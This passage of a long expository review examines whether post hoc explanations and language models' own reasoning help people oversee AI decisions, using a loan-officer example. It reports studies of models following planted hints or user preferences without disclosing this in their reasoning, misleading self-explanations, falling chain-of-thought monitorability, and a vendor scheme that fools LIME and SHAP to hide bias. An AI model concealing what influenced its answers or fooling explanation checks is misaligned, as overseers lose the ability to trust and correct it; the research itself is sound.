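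In both cases, once LIME had pointed to the fault, anyone could see it and recognise it as a fault. The husky experiment also lacked a comparison group, so some students may have noticed the snow only because they looked twice. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, set a harder test. A spurious cue accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. One hip-fracture model, for example, had learned to rely on the type of scanner. The researchers planted three such cues (a text tag, stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They confirmed that a model relied on a cue by adding it to other images and checking that the model's prediction switched to the associated class for more than 85 per cent of them. For comparison, they trained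 sound models that ignored the cues.

Saliency maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, whether or not the model relied on it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For the dog photographs, the four saliency methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 with the faulty model and between 0.73 and 0.81 with the sound one. A reader who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned very little about which model she was looking at. The methods barely revealed the blurred background.

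They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The median ratings were:

| Support | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
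| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning, although unwarned people with saliency maps or concept scores did give the faulty model a median rating one point lower than the sound one. A rating of 3 would still not keep a faulty model out of a hospital. The influential training images made people equally lukewarm about both models, which shifted their criterion without helping them tell the models apart.

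*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, proposes a different way of scoring the methods when the cue is unknown, and concludes that some may be able to detect it. This does not show whether a person would then notice the cue.

Professionals have trouble too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave eleven data scientists a model of people's incomes, a tutorial and an explanation tool. Six had a GAM, and five had SHAP applied to a more complex model. The researchers had altered the data to create problems that data scientists commonly meet, and asked questions that should have led the participants to notice them.

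| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| For a tenth of high earners, the average age (38) replaced the real one | 4 of 11 |
| The same type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features recorded the same education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| The data came from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| The model made errors that suggested improvements | 8 of 11 |

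The highest figure is for whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, a question that needs no explanation tool. Most participants missed four of the other five problems, though all were visible in the charts to someone who knew what to look for. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and some took a tool's public availability as a reason to trust it. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, respondents did the same even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense, although the more experienced did so less often. A loan officer with a heavy caseload is unlikely to read these charts better than specialists who had a tutorial at hand.

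### When the explanation is wrong

A post hoc explanation can also be wrong about the model, because it is an approximation. LIME's linear formula will be unfaithful if the model's behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the case. The features LIME uses may be unable to express what the model is doing. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", which no selection of greyed-out patches could explain. Chance also affects the explanations, because LIME draws its altered copies at random. Its inventors considered it fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

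SHAP's weakness is that it assumes features are independent. To estimate a score without the applicant's income, it substitutes incomes from other people, so the model may end up scoring a surgeon who earns a student's wage. No such person appeared in the model's training data, so the result may have little to do with how the model scores real applicants.

The legal scholars Babic and Cohen call post hoc explanations "insincere", according to a review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Such explanations offer reasons that could plausibly explain the system's decision, with no guarantee that they are the actual ones. A guarantee is hardly possible, because an explanation has to be simpler than the model to be useful. The criticism is a little too sweeping for Shapley values, which are an exact answer to a precisely defined question when they are computed exactly,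 though the officer usually has a different question.

This is also why methods can disagree about the same output. Suppose we fit a LIME-style formula to the four credit scores from before, giving the full application a weight of 1, a copy missing one feature 0.5, and a copy missing both 0.1. The best fit gives income +24 and debt −6, on top of a starting value of 46.7, where SHAP gave +22.5 and −7.5 on top of 50. LIME's numbers add up to 64.7 instead of 65. Other weights would give different numbers, and equal weights would give income and debt exactly their Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee note that LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb and do not, in general, reproduce Shapley values.

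In Hase and Bansal's study, three methods gave quite different explanations of why a model had classified a film review as positive. The review read "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The anchor method identified the word "bittersweet" as sufficient for that classification. LIME listed five words, all with tiny weights, which suggested that no particular word mattered much. The counterfactual method changed three words, including "bittersweet", to get a negative classification. Participants had to predict how the model would classify the review if it called the film "teary" and its events "devoid". The classification changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 responses were correct. Each explanation could be accurate, because a word can be sufficient for an output without being necessary for it. An operator who sees only one of them cannot tell what the others would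 have shown.

A dishonest vendor can also exploit the gap between a model and its explanation. LIME and the common versions of SHAP probe a model with altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real application. The vendor can build a system that detects these artificial inputs and applies a harmless rule based on income to them, while using nationality to decide on real applicants. The explanation then wrongly shows income as the deciding factor. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind on both methods in 2020. The loan officer could not detect the deception from her screen, but the bank could find the bias by comparing approval rates for real applicants of different nationalities.

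### Models that people can read

Because of these problems, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. An officer who can see the formula that produced a score does not need an approximate explanation, which might misrepresent the model or conflict with another method's explanation. Readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, despite the usual objection that they are less so. In Kaur and colleagues' study, the GAM was right on 90.7 per cent of test cases and the more complex model on 90.4 per cent. Rudin's advice is much harder to follow for images or free text. For example, a bank that wants an AI system to draft credit reports has no readable alternative of similar ability.

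An explanation has to be useful to people as well as faithful to the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested what people do with a formula they can read. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its prediction. The predictions were practically identical in all conditions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

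In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. The two-feature formula did not lead people to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates.

The researchers then added an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it set the price far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

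In one further experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the last experiment, but disappeared again when a message told people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The most likely explanation is that the formula had drawn attention away from the apartment. The participants were lay people working with one simple model. A professional valuer would presumably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment, but might still miss something subtler after dozens of valuations in a day.

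Kaur and colleagues saw over-trust and misuse with the GAM as well as with SHAP, so being able to read the true model did not protect data scientists either. Still, the apartment experiments offer a good argument for readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartment the model would misprice because they had read its formula and seen the price it assigned to bathrooms. They had time to study the model and were looking for a way to break it. A bank's model reviewers can do the same before the system goes live, but an officer handling a file usually can't.

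## Explanations that language models give of themselves

LIME and SHAP explain a model from the outside, but a language model can also explain its own decisions when asked. If the bank's next system is a language model that reads the whole application, the loan officer will get its reasons in ordinary sentences and can ask follow-up questions.

A language model can write the reasons for its answer before or after the answer itself. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model works through the problem in writing and then answers. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length, although some products show users only the final answer. In a post-hoc explanation, the model answers first and then justifies the answer. Chain-of-thought reasoning can affect the answer, but a post-hoc explanation cannot, because the model writes one word or part of a word at a time and each depends only on the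 text before it.

Neither the explanation a language model gives for its answer nor the reasoning it writes beforehand is a record of the computation. MYCIN could display the rules it had run, but a language model calculates every word from billions of learned weights and has no list of reasons to display. Its explanation is more output, which training has shaped to resemble the explanations people write. Even reasoning written before the answer can omit what influenced the answer, or support an answer the model would have given anyway. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied considerably by task.

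*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. A user had asked for a short story about any two of 14 television shows. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

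### Cues that models leave out

Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they count the hint as having influenced it and check whether the reasoning mentions that influence.

Young ran the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 academic questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 40 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 90 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), with no clear relation to size. Models acknowledged 79 per cent of hints that came from a stolen answer key, but only 54 per cent of those that gave a professor's opinion and 36 per cent of those that cited the model's own earlier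 answer. The last two types are more relevant to a bank, whose files are much more likely to contain a colleague's opinion or an earlier decision.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. An Anthropic team reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 per cent. Young got 75 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because his hints were more explicit and his standard for an acknowledgement was looser. His two ways of scoring the reasoning also gave different results. A language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion found this in 54 per cent of cases, while a method that first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" gave 97 per cent. Apparently, many models mentioned the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for their answer. Such a mention might still have made an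 attentive reader suspicious.

In a keyword count, about 88 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with about 29 per cent of the final answers, so someone who read only the final answer would usually not have seen it mentioned. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. The instructions asked only for a choice of answer, so a short reply would leave out most of the reasoning, including the hint. Young's suggestion that models systematically suppress mention of the hint therefore goes beyond the evidence.

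AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search, can pick up cues from what the tools return as well as from the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, studied this in 15 models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The models answered questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. A cue revealed which side the user preferred. It came either in the user's message or from a tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails or browsing history. The researchers then calculated how often a model took the user's side without recording a decision to do so:

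Unverbalized adoption rate = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision)

If a model follows the cue half the time and records the decision in 60 per cent of those cases, its rate of unrecorded decisions is 20 per cent. For all 15 models, this rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came from a tool. Every model also recorded the decision less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material. Some answers may have matched the user's side by coincidence, so the absolute rates are less certain than the comparisons.

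Instructing the models to attribute every relevant fact to its source did not reliably help. The gap between how well they recorded cues from tools and cues in the user's message narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models got worse at recording cues in the user's message. Gema and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for answers that had followed the user's preference. It scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer raised the score by at most 0.02 for cues in the user's message and made no detectable difference for cues from tools.

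Written reasoning may also be getting less informative in the most capable models. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning what it is doing.

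Explanations given after the answer can omit even more. Karvonen and colleagues collected cases in which a user's stated opinion had changed a model's verdict on whether someone had behaved badly, then asked the model to explain its verdict. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B never attributed its verdict to the user's opinion.

### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Mayne and colleagues object that hint experiments become less useful as models improve, because more capable models follow fewer hints. This is somewhat premature, because the models Young tested still switched to the hinted answer in 20 to 45 per cent of cases on average. But a hint experiment also reveals only one omission, and an explanation that leaves out a planted hint may still contain a good deal of information about how the model treats ordinary cases.

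Mayne and colleagues measured that information through counterfactual simulation, with five language models as the predictors. They tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar records. The records came from seven datasets on three diseases, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas.

Explanations from all 18 models made the models' answers easier to predict. They closed 11 to 37 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction (the Normalized Simulatability Gain), which raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. No predictor could close all of the remaining gap, because the models do not always give the same answer to the same question. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have closed 78 per cent of the gap, while the model's explanations closed 36 per cent. The benefit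 varied by subject, from 43 per cent on diabetes to 6 per cent on moral dilemmas.

Some explanations did harm. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five of their predictors get the answer wrong after reading it. They give rates for ten models, including 6 per cent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 8 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 15 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of the ten.

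One of GPT-5.2's misleading explanations concerned a vehicle about to kill four men, where swerving would kill four women instead. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. A reader would expect it to continue straight whoever was in front of the vehicle. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle can't explain that second choice, whereas a preference for saving women would explain both. Each choice came from a single run, so the reversal could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

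The first explanation looks reasonable by itself, and the problem shows only in the second case. A loan officer usually sees one applicant at a time, so if the model refused a woman for her short employment history, the officer would not see whether it would have approved a man with the same history. Concealed bias does not seem to be the main cause of misleading explanations, though. When the models predicted people's incomes, explanations misled the predictors more often if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have difficulty describing how they use the relevant factors.

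### Whether models know themselves better than others do

An explanation could help a predictor without reporting the model's own reasons, because any sensible discussion of heart disease might help predict what a sensible model will answer. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of the gap. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information that a model has about itself and an outside observer lacks. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which does not produce hidden reasoning, so it cannot come entirely from models reading back their hidden reasoning.

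Models' own explanations have a real but small advantage over explanations written by other models. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations closed 35.9 per cent of the gap and other models' explanations closed 31.7 per cent. Across the five families, other models' explanations provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit of the models' own. Any capable model that saw the same record and answer could therefore provide most of what made the explanations useful.

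Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and, in separate versions, each other's. With the same amount of training data, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This result does not directly contradict that of Mayne and colleagues, because it concerns yes-or-no predictions after training instead of freely written explanations. Earlier experiments with planted hints also produced results that differ from this one, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or may appear only with more training data.

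### What people gain from the explanations

All the predictors in these experiments were language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can make predictions without using the explanations they receive. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both language models and people. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a related question. They made the prediction again with GPT-4's explanation, which was either chain-of-thought reasoning or a post-hoc justification.

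| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The increase in accuracy was about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. It closes about 5 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction, less than half the lowest figure for any model in Mayne and colleagues' study, although the tasks were different. People's confidence in their predictions rose far more than their accuracy, though some of the rise in confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time.

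In the same study, language models gained much more from explanations than people did. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker of two predictors and 15 points for the stronger. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's prediction matched the person's only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about half by chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and language models, but on these figures that overstates the benefit to people. Gains measured with language models are a poor guide to what the loan officer would learn from explanations.

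The participants' comments suggest that an explanation helps when its details apply directly to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, which a participant could apply to a question about whether students were guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use the second example to illustrate how persuasive details that do not determine the model's next answer can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

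In their June 2026 study of questions about a text passage, Hong and Roth tested how well a language model (the predictor) could predict the answers of the model being explained. Seeing that model's chain-of-thought reasoning improved the predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Naming the most influential sentence, an attribution method from the previous section, added 10 to 17 points, and post-hoc explanations added 3 to 4. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The predictor then correctly expected the explained model to give no answer about when the Eastern office was founded.

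Much of this information was about the passage rather than the model. When the predictor used Llama's reasoning to predict two other models' answers, it still gained 18 points on average, compared with 24 when it predicted Llama's own answers. The advantage of chain-of-thought reasoning over post-hoc explanations may be specific to this task, because the two kinds helped language models about equally in the study with volunteers.

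### Training models to explain themselves

If models explain themselves poorly because nobody has taught them to do it, training might help. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that searches conversations for surprising behaviour and then edits the prompt to look for the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a short function called randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of numbers the function could produce in 26 of 30 runs. When the system renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 runs. The original names had caused the error, since the function does not treat those values as a maximum and a minimum.

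The researchers used tens of thousands of such investigations to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own behaviour. They then gave the explanations to five other language models, which had to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Explanations written before the training helped none of the five. Explanations written after it helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The training had taught the models to explain their behaviour confidently and specifically, but the explanations were often wrong. The stronger predictors could already work out much of the answer from the conversation, so a wrong explanation was more likely to turn a correct prediction into an incorrect one.

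A version of the hint test, given to the same models, shows more precisely what they had learned. The hint had changed the model's answer in half of the cases and made no difference in the rest. A good explanation cites the hint as a reason only when it changed the answer.

| Model and cue | Training | Blamed a cue that had changed the answer | Blamed a cue that had made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
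| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | Before | 1% | 1% |
| | After | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | Before | 9% | 1% |
| | After | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | Before | 0% | 0% |
| | After | 61% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | Before | 38% | 3% |
| | After | 70% | 29% |

The small model learned to attribute its answers to the cue almost regardless of whether the cue had affected them. In signal detection terms, its criterion shifted but its sensitivity (d′) did not improve. An operator who saw only the cases in the third column would think the training had been very successful. The large model did learn to recognise when a user's opinion had influenced its answer. With exam hints, its overall accuracy rose slightly, from about 68 to 71 per cent, but its d′ fell from about 1.6 to 1.1 because it now attributed so many answers to hints that had not affected them.

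Training worked better when the two models only had to answer yes or no to whether a particular change would alter their behaviour. Both improved substantially on new cases. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that had read the same conversation, so an operator could have asked that model instead.

Three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features did not help either. When Karvonen and colleagues gave them to Claude Opus 4.8, its predictions were no better than without them. The tools' output often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. One tool's output explicitly included the link for only 3 of 479 changes that had altered the behaviour.

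### How an informative explanation can fail an overseer

Mayne and colleagues found that untrained explanations helped. Karvonen and colleagues found that they did not, and suggest that the difference is due to the tasks. Mayne and colleagues used tasks that involved classifying tidy records with a few features, and most answers followed from familiar factors such as age or blood pressure. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately collected behaviour that was surprising or mistaken. A model tends to explain an answer with reasons that would normally justify it, so its explanations are most accurate when it has behaved normally.

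An invented example shows how the average can hide this. Suppose that, without explanations, a predictor correctly predicts the model's decisions on 80 per cent of a bank's 1,000 files. In 900 ordinary files, the model's stated reasons are roughly its real ones, and the explanations raise the predictor's accuracy to 88 per cent. In the other 100, something irrelevant, such as a previous officer's note, has influenced the model's decision, and the explanations mislead the predictor, whose accuracy falls to 40 per cent. Overall, the predictor gets 832 files right instead of 800, which closes 16 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction and would count as a positive result in Mayne and colleagues' study. But the loan officer's main job is to catch the 100 files, and for those she would be better off without the explanations.

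Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so it is unclear how well their results carry over to a model that is trying to hide something.

An officer can at least test a reason the model gives by changing the application. If the model cites high debt for a refusal, she can lower the debt and run the application again. The model can also propose the change itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the changes proposed by larger models were more likely to alter those models' decisions. Guiding the models with rationales produced smaller changes that agreed better with human judgement but were less faithful to what the models would do. These tests cover only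 reasons that the model gives or the officer thinks of. If a previous officer's note influenced the decision and the explanation does not mention it, she has no particular reason to remove the note and try again.

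## Whether explanations help operators tell right outputs from wrong ones

An explanation always comes with an output, so comparing people who get both with people who get no help does not show which of the two caused any difference. In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI's answer, and 88.5 per cent with the answer and a saliency map. The answer alone produced 5.2 of the 6 points gained, and the other 0.8 was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists this among the studies in which explanations improved clinicians' decisions, and cites the rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent.

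A bank could easily make the same mistake. If its loan officers make better decisions after it starts giving them AI recommendations with reasons, the improvement may come entirely from the recommendations. To learn what the reasons add, the bank would have to compare these officers with others who see only the recommendations.

### Average effects

Haag's meta-analysis pools 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options. To put the results on a common scale, it divides the difference between two groups' average accuracy by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. On this scale, people who received an AI's answer with an explanation scored 0.52 higher than people without any support, a medium-sized effect, but only 0.09 higher (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.16) than people who received the AI's answer alone. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment on used-car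 prices, the standard deviation of individual accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.52 would be about six points and an effect of 0.09 about one.

The true benefit may be smaller than one point. Studies at high risk of bias, for example because the researchers excluded many participants or did not say how they had assigned people to groups, found an average benefit of 0.28 over AI alone. Studies at low risk found 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. But some of the AI-only groups also saw a confidence score, which may have reduced the measured benefit of explanations. The effect did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

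An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, covered only nine articles and found no effect of explanations compared with AI predictions alone. According to Haag, its estimate was about as small as the newer one, so the two analyses differ mainly in whether they had enough data to distinguish a very small effect from none.

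*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a broader study that pooled 106 experiments. It compared people working with an AI to people working alone, and to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | AI and explanation against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
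| Haag | AI and explanation against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Haag, low risk of bias only | AI and explanation against AI alone | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

On average, AI helped people, but a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers spend less effort on them. Their evidence about explanations points in the same direction as Haag's but is weaker, because they compare experiments that also differ in many other ways, whereas Haag compares groups within the same experiment.

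The results did depend on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the pair outperformed both the person and the AI alone (effect size 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on two different tasks. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. The likely reason is that people who know a subject well can also tell when the AI is wrong. This is discouraging for oversight, because as AI systems improve, more operators will be less accurate than the system they oversee.

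### Following more advice of both kinds

All of these averages measure accuracy, which can rise even when people get no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points. People who saw explanations followed 74.6 per cent of the AI's right verdicts, compared with 69.9 per cent for people who did not. They overrode 37.7 per cent of its wrong verdicts, compared with 40.0 per cent, a difference that was not significant. The gain therefore came from following more right verdicts, and there is no sign that people caught more wrong ones. The result for wrong verdicts is rather uncertain because each participant saw only about four of them, and the experiment could have missed a real change of several points in either direction.

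The same experiment also shows that a display can make people follow an AI more often without helping them judge whether it is right. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the overall verdict was equally likely to be right whether or not the separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical details agreed. People nevertheless treated agreement as a sign that the AI was right. When they could see that the two verdicts agreed, they followed 80.0 per cent of right overall verdicts and overrode 25.0 per cent of wrong ones, compared with 70.8 and 37.5 per cent when they could not see this. Seeing that the verdicts disagreed hardly changed what they did.

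On the listings where the verdicts agreed, accuracy rose by 3.8 points, while d′ fell from about 0.23 to 0.17. This would look like a success in a meta-analysis of accuracy. The participants' response was understandable, since two opinions that agree are often better than one, and nobody told them afterwards which verdicts had been right. But all the verdicts came from one language model, GPT-5.1, which could easily make the same mistake twice. Similarly, if a loan officer's system reached the same conclusion from the application letter and from the credit file, she might treat these as two independent opinions, although the second would add little to the first.

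Earlier studies found similar results. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether or not it was right. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan and Marusich found that people had some ability to tell when an AI was right, but that explanations did not significantly change that ability.

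Language models can also generate arguments for their answers, which might make the problem worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 online participants to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70 per cent of the time. A quarter saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

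Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. Only the neutral explanations significantly increased reliance on the AI, although the researchers had expected reliance to rise as the explanations became more persuasive. The extreme ones had less effect, perhaps because people found the exaggeration unconvincing. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why following a mostly correct AI more often did not make people more accurate.

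In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of the explanation by showing them one at a time. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, which was either a heat map or a few sentences from a language model. They could change their answer at each stage.

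| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but they became more confident only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. The sample was small, and by the last stage the students had already committed to an answer twice, which may have made them reluctant to change it again.

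A second experiment avoided that problem by giving each group of students only one kind of support. Students without AI solved 24.6 per cent of the puzzles, and the groups with AI solved between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probabilities for each option did not significantly change accuracy. Students who saw written explanations corrected 16 per cent of the AI's errors, and those who saw probabilities corrected 38 per cent. That difference could be due to chance, however, because each group had only 20 students.

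### Clinicians

Most of these participants had no special knowledge of the task. Clinicians might get more from an explanation because they can compare it with what they know about the disease.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

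Spitzer and colleagues' data do not establish their conclusion that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct its errors. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave a plain diagnosis. That 5-point difference could account for a large part of the 7.2 points. When the researchers looked only at cases in which all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. However, they point out that this also removed cases in which support could have made the most difference, and an analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

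Radiologists followed 30 per cent of wrong diagnoses when these came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25 and 31 per cent when they came with little or no explanation. So the reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. They did much worse with the list of five, giving its first diagnosis in 63 to 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking about what might be missing.

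Explanations ought to be especially useful when a model has a systematic fault, because the same odd reason should appear repeatedly. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time without AI. Biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points, and biased predictions explained with heat maps lowered it by 9.1. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no good evidence that the heat maps protected the clinicians from the bias.

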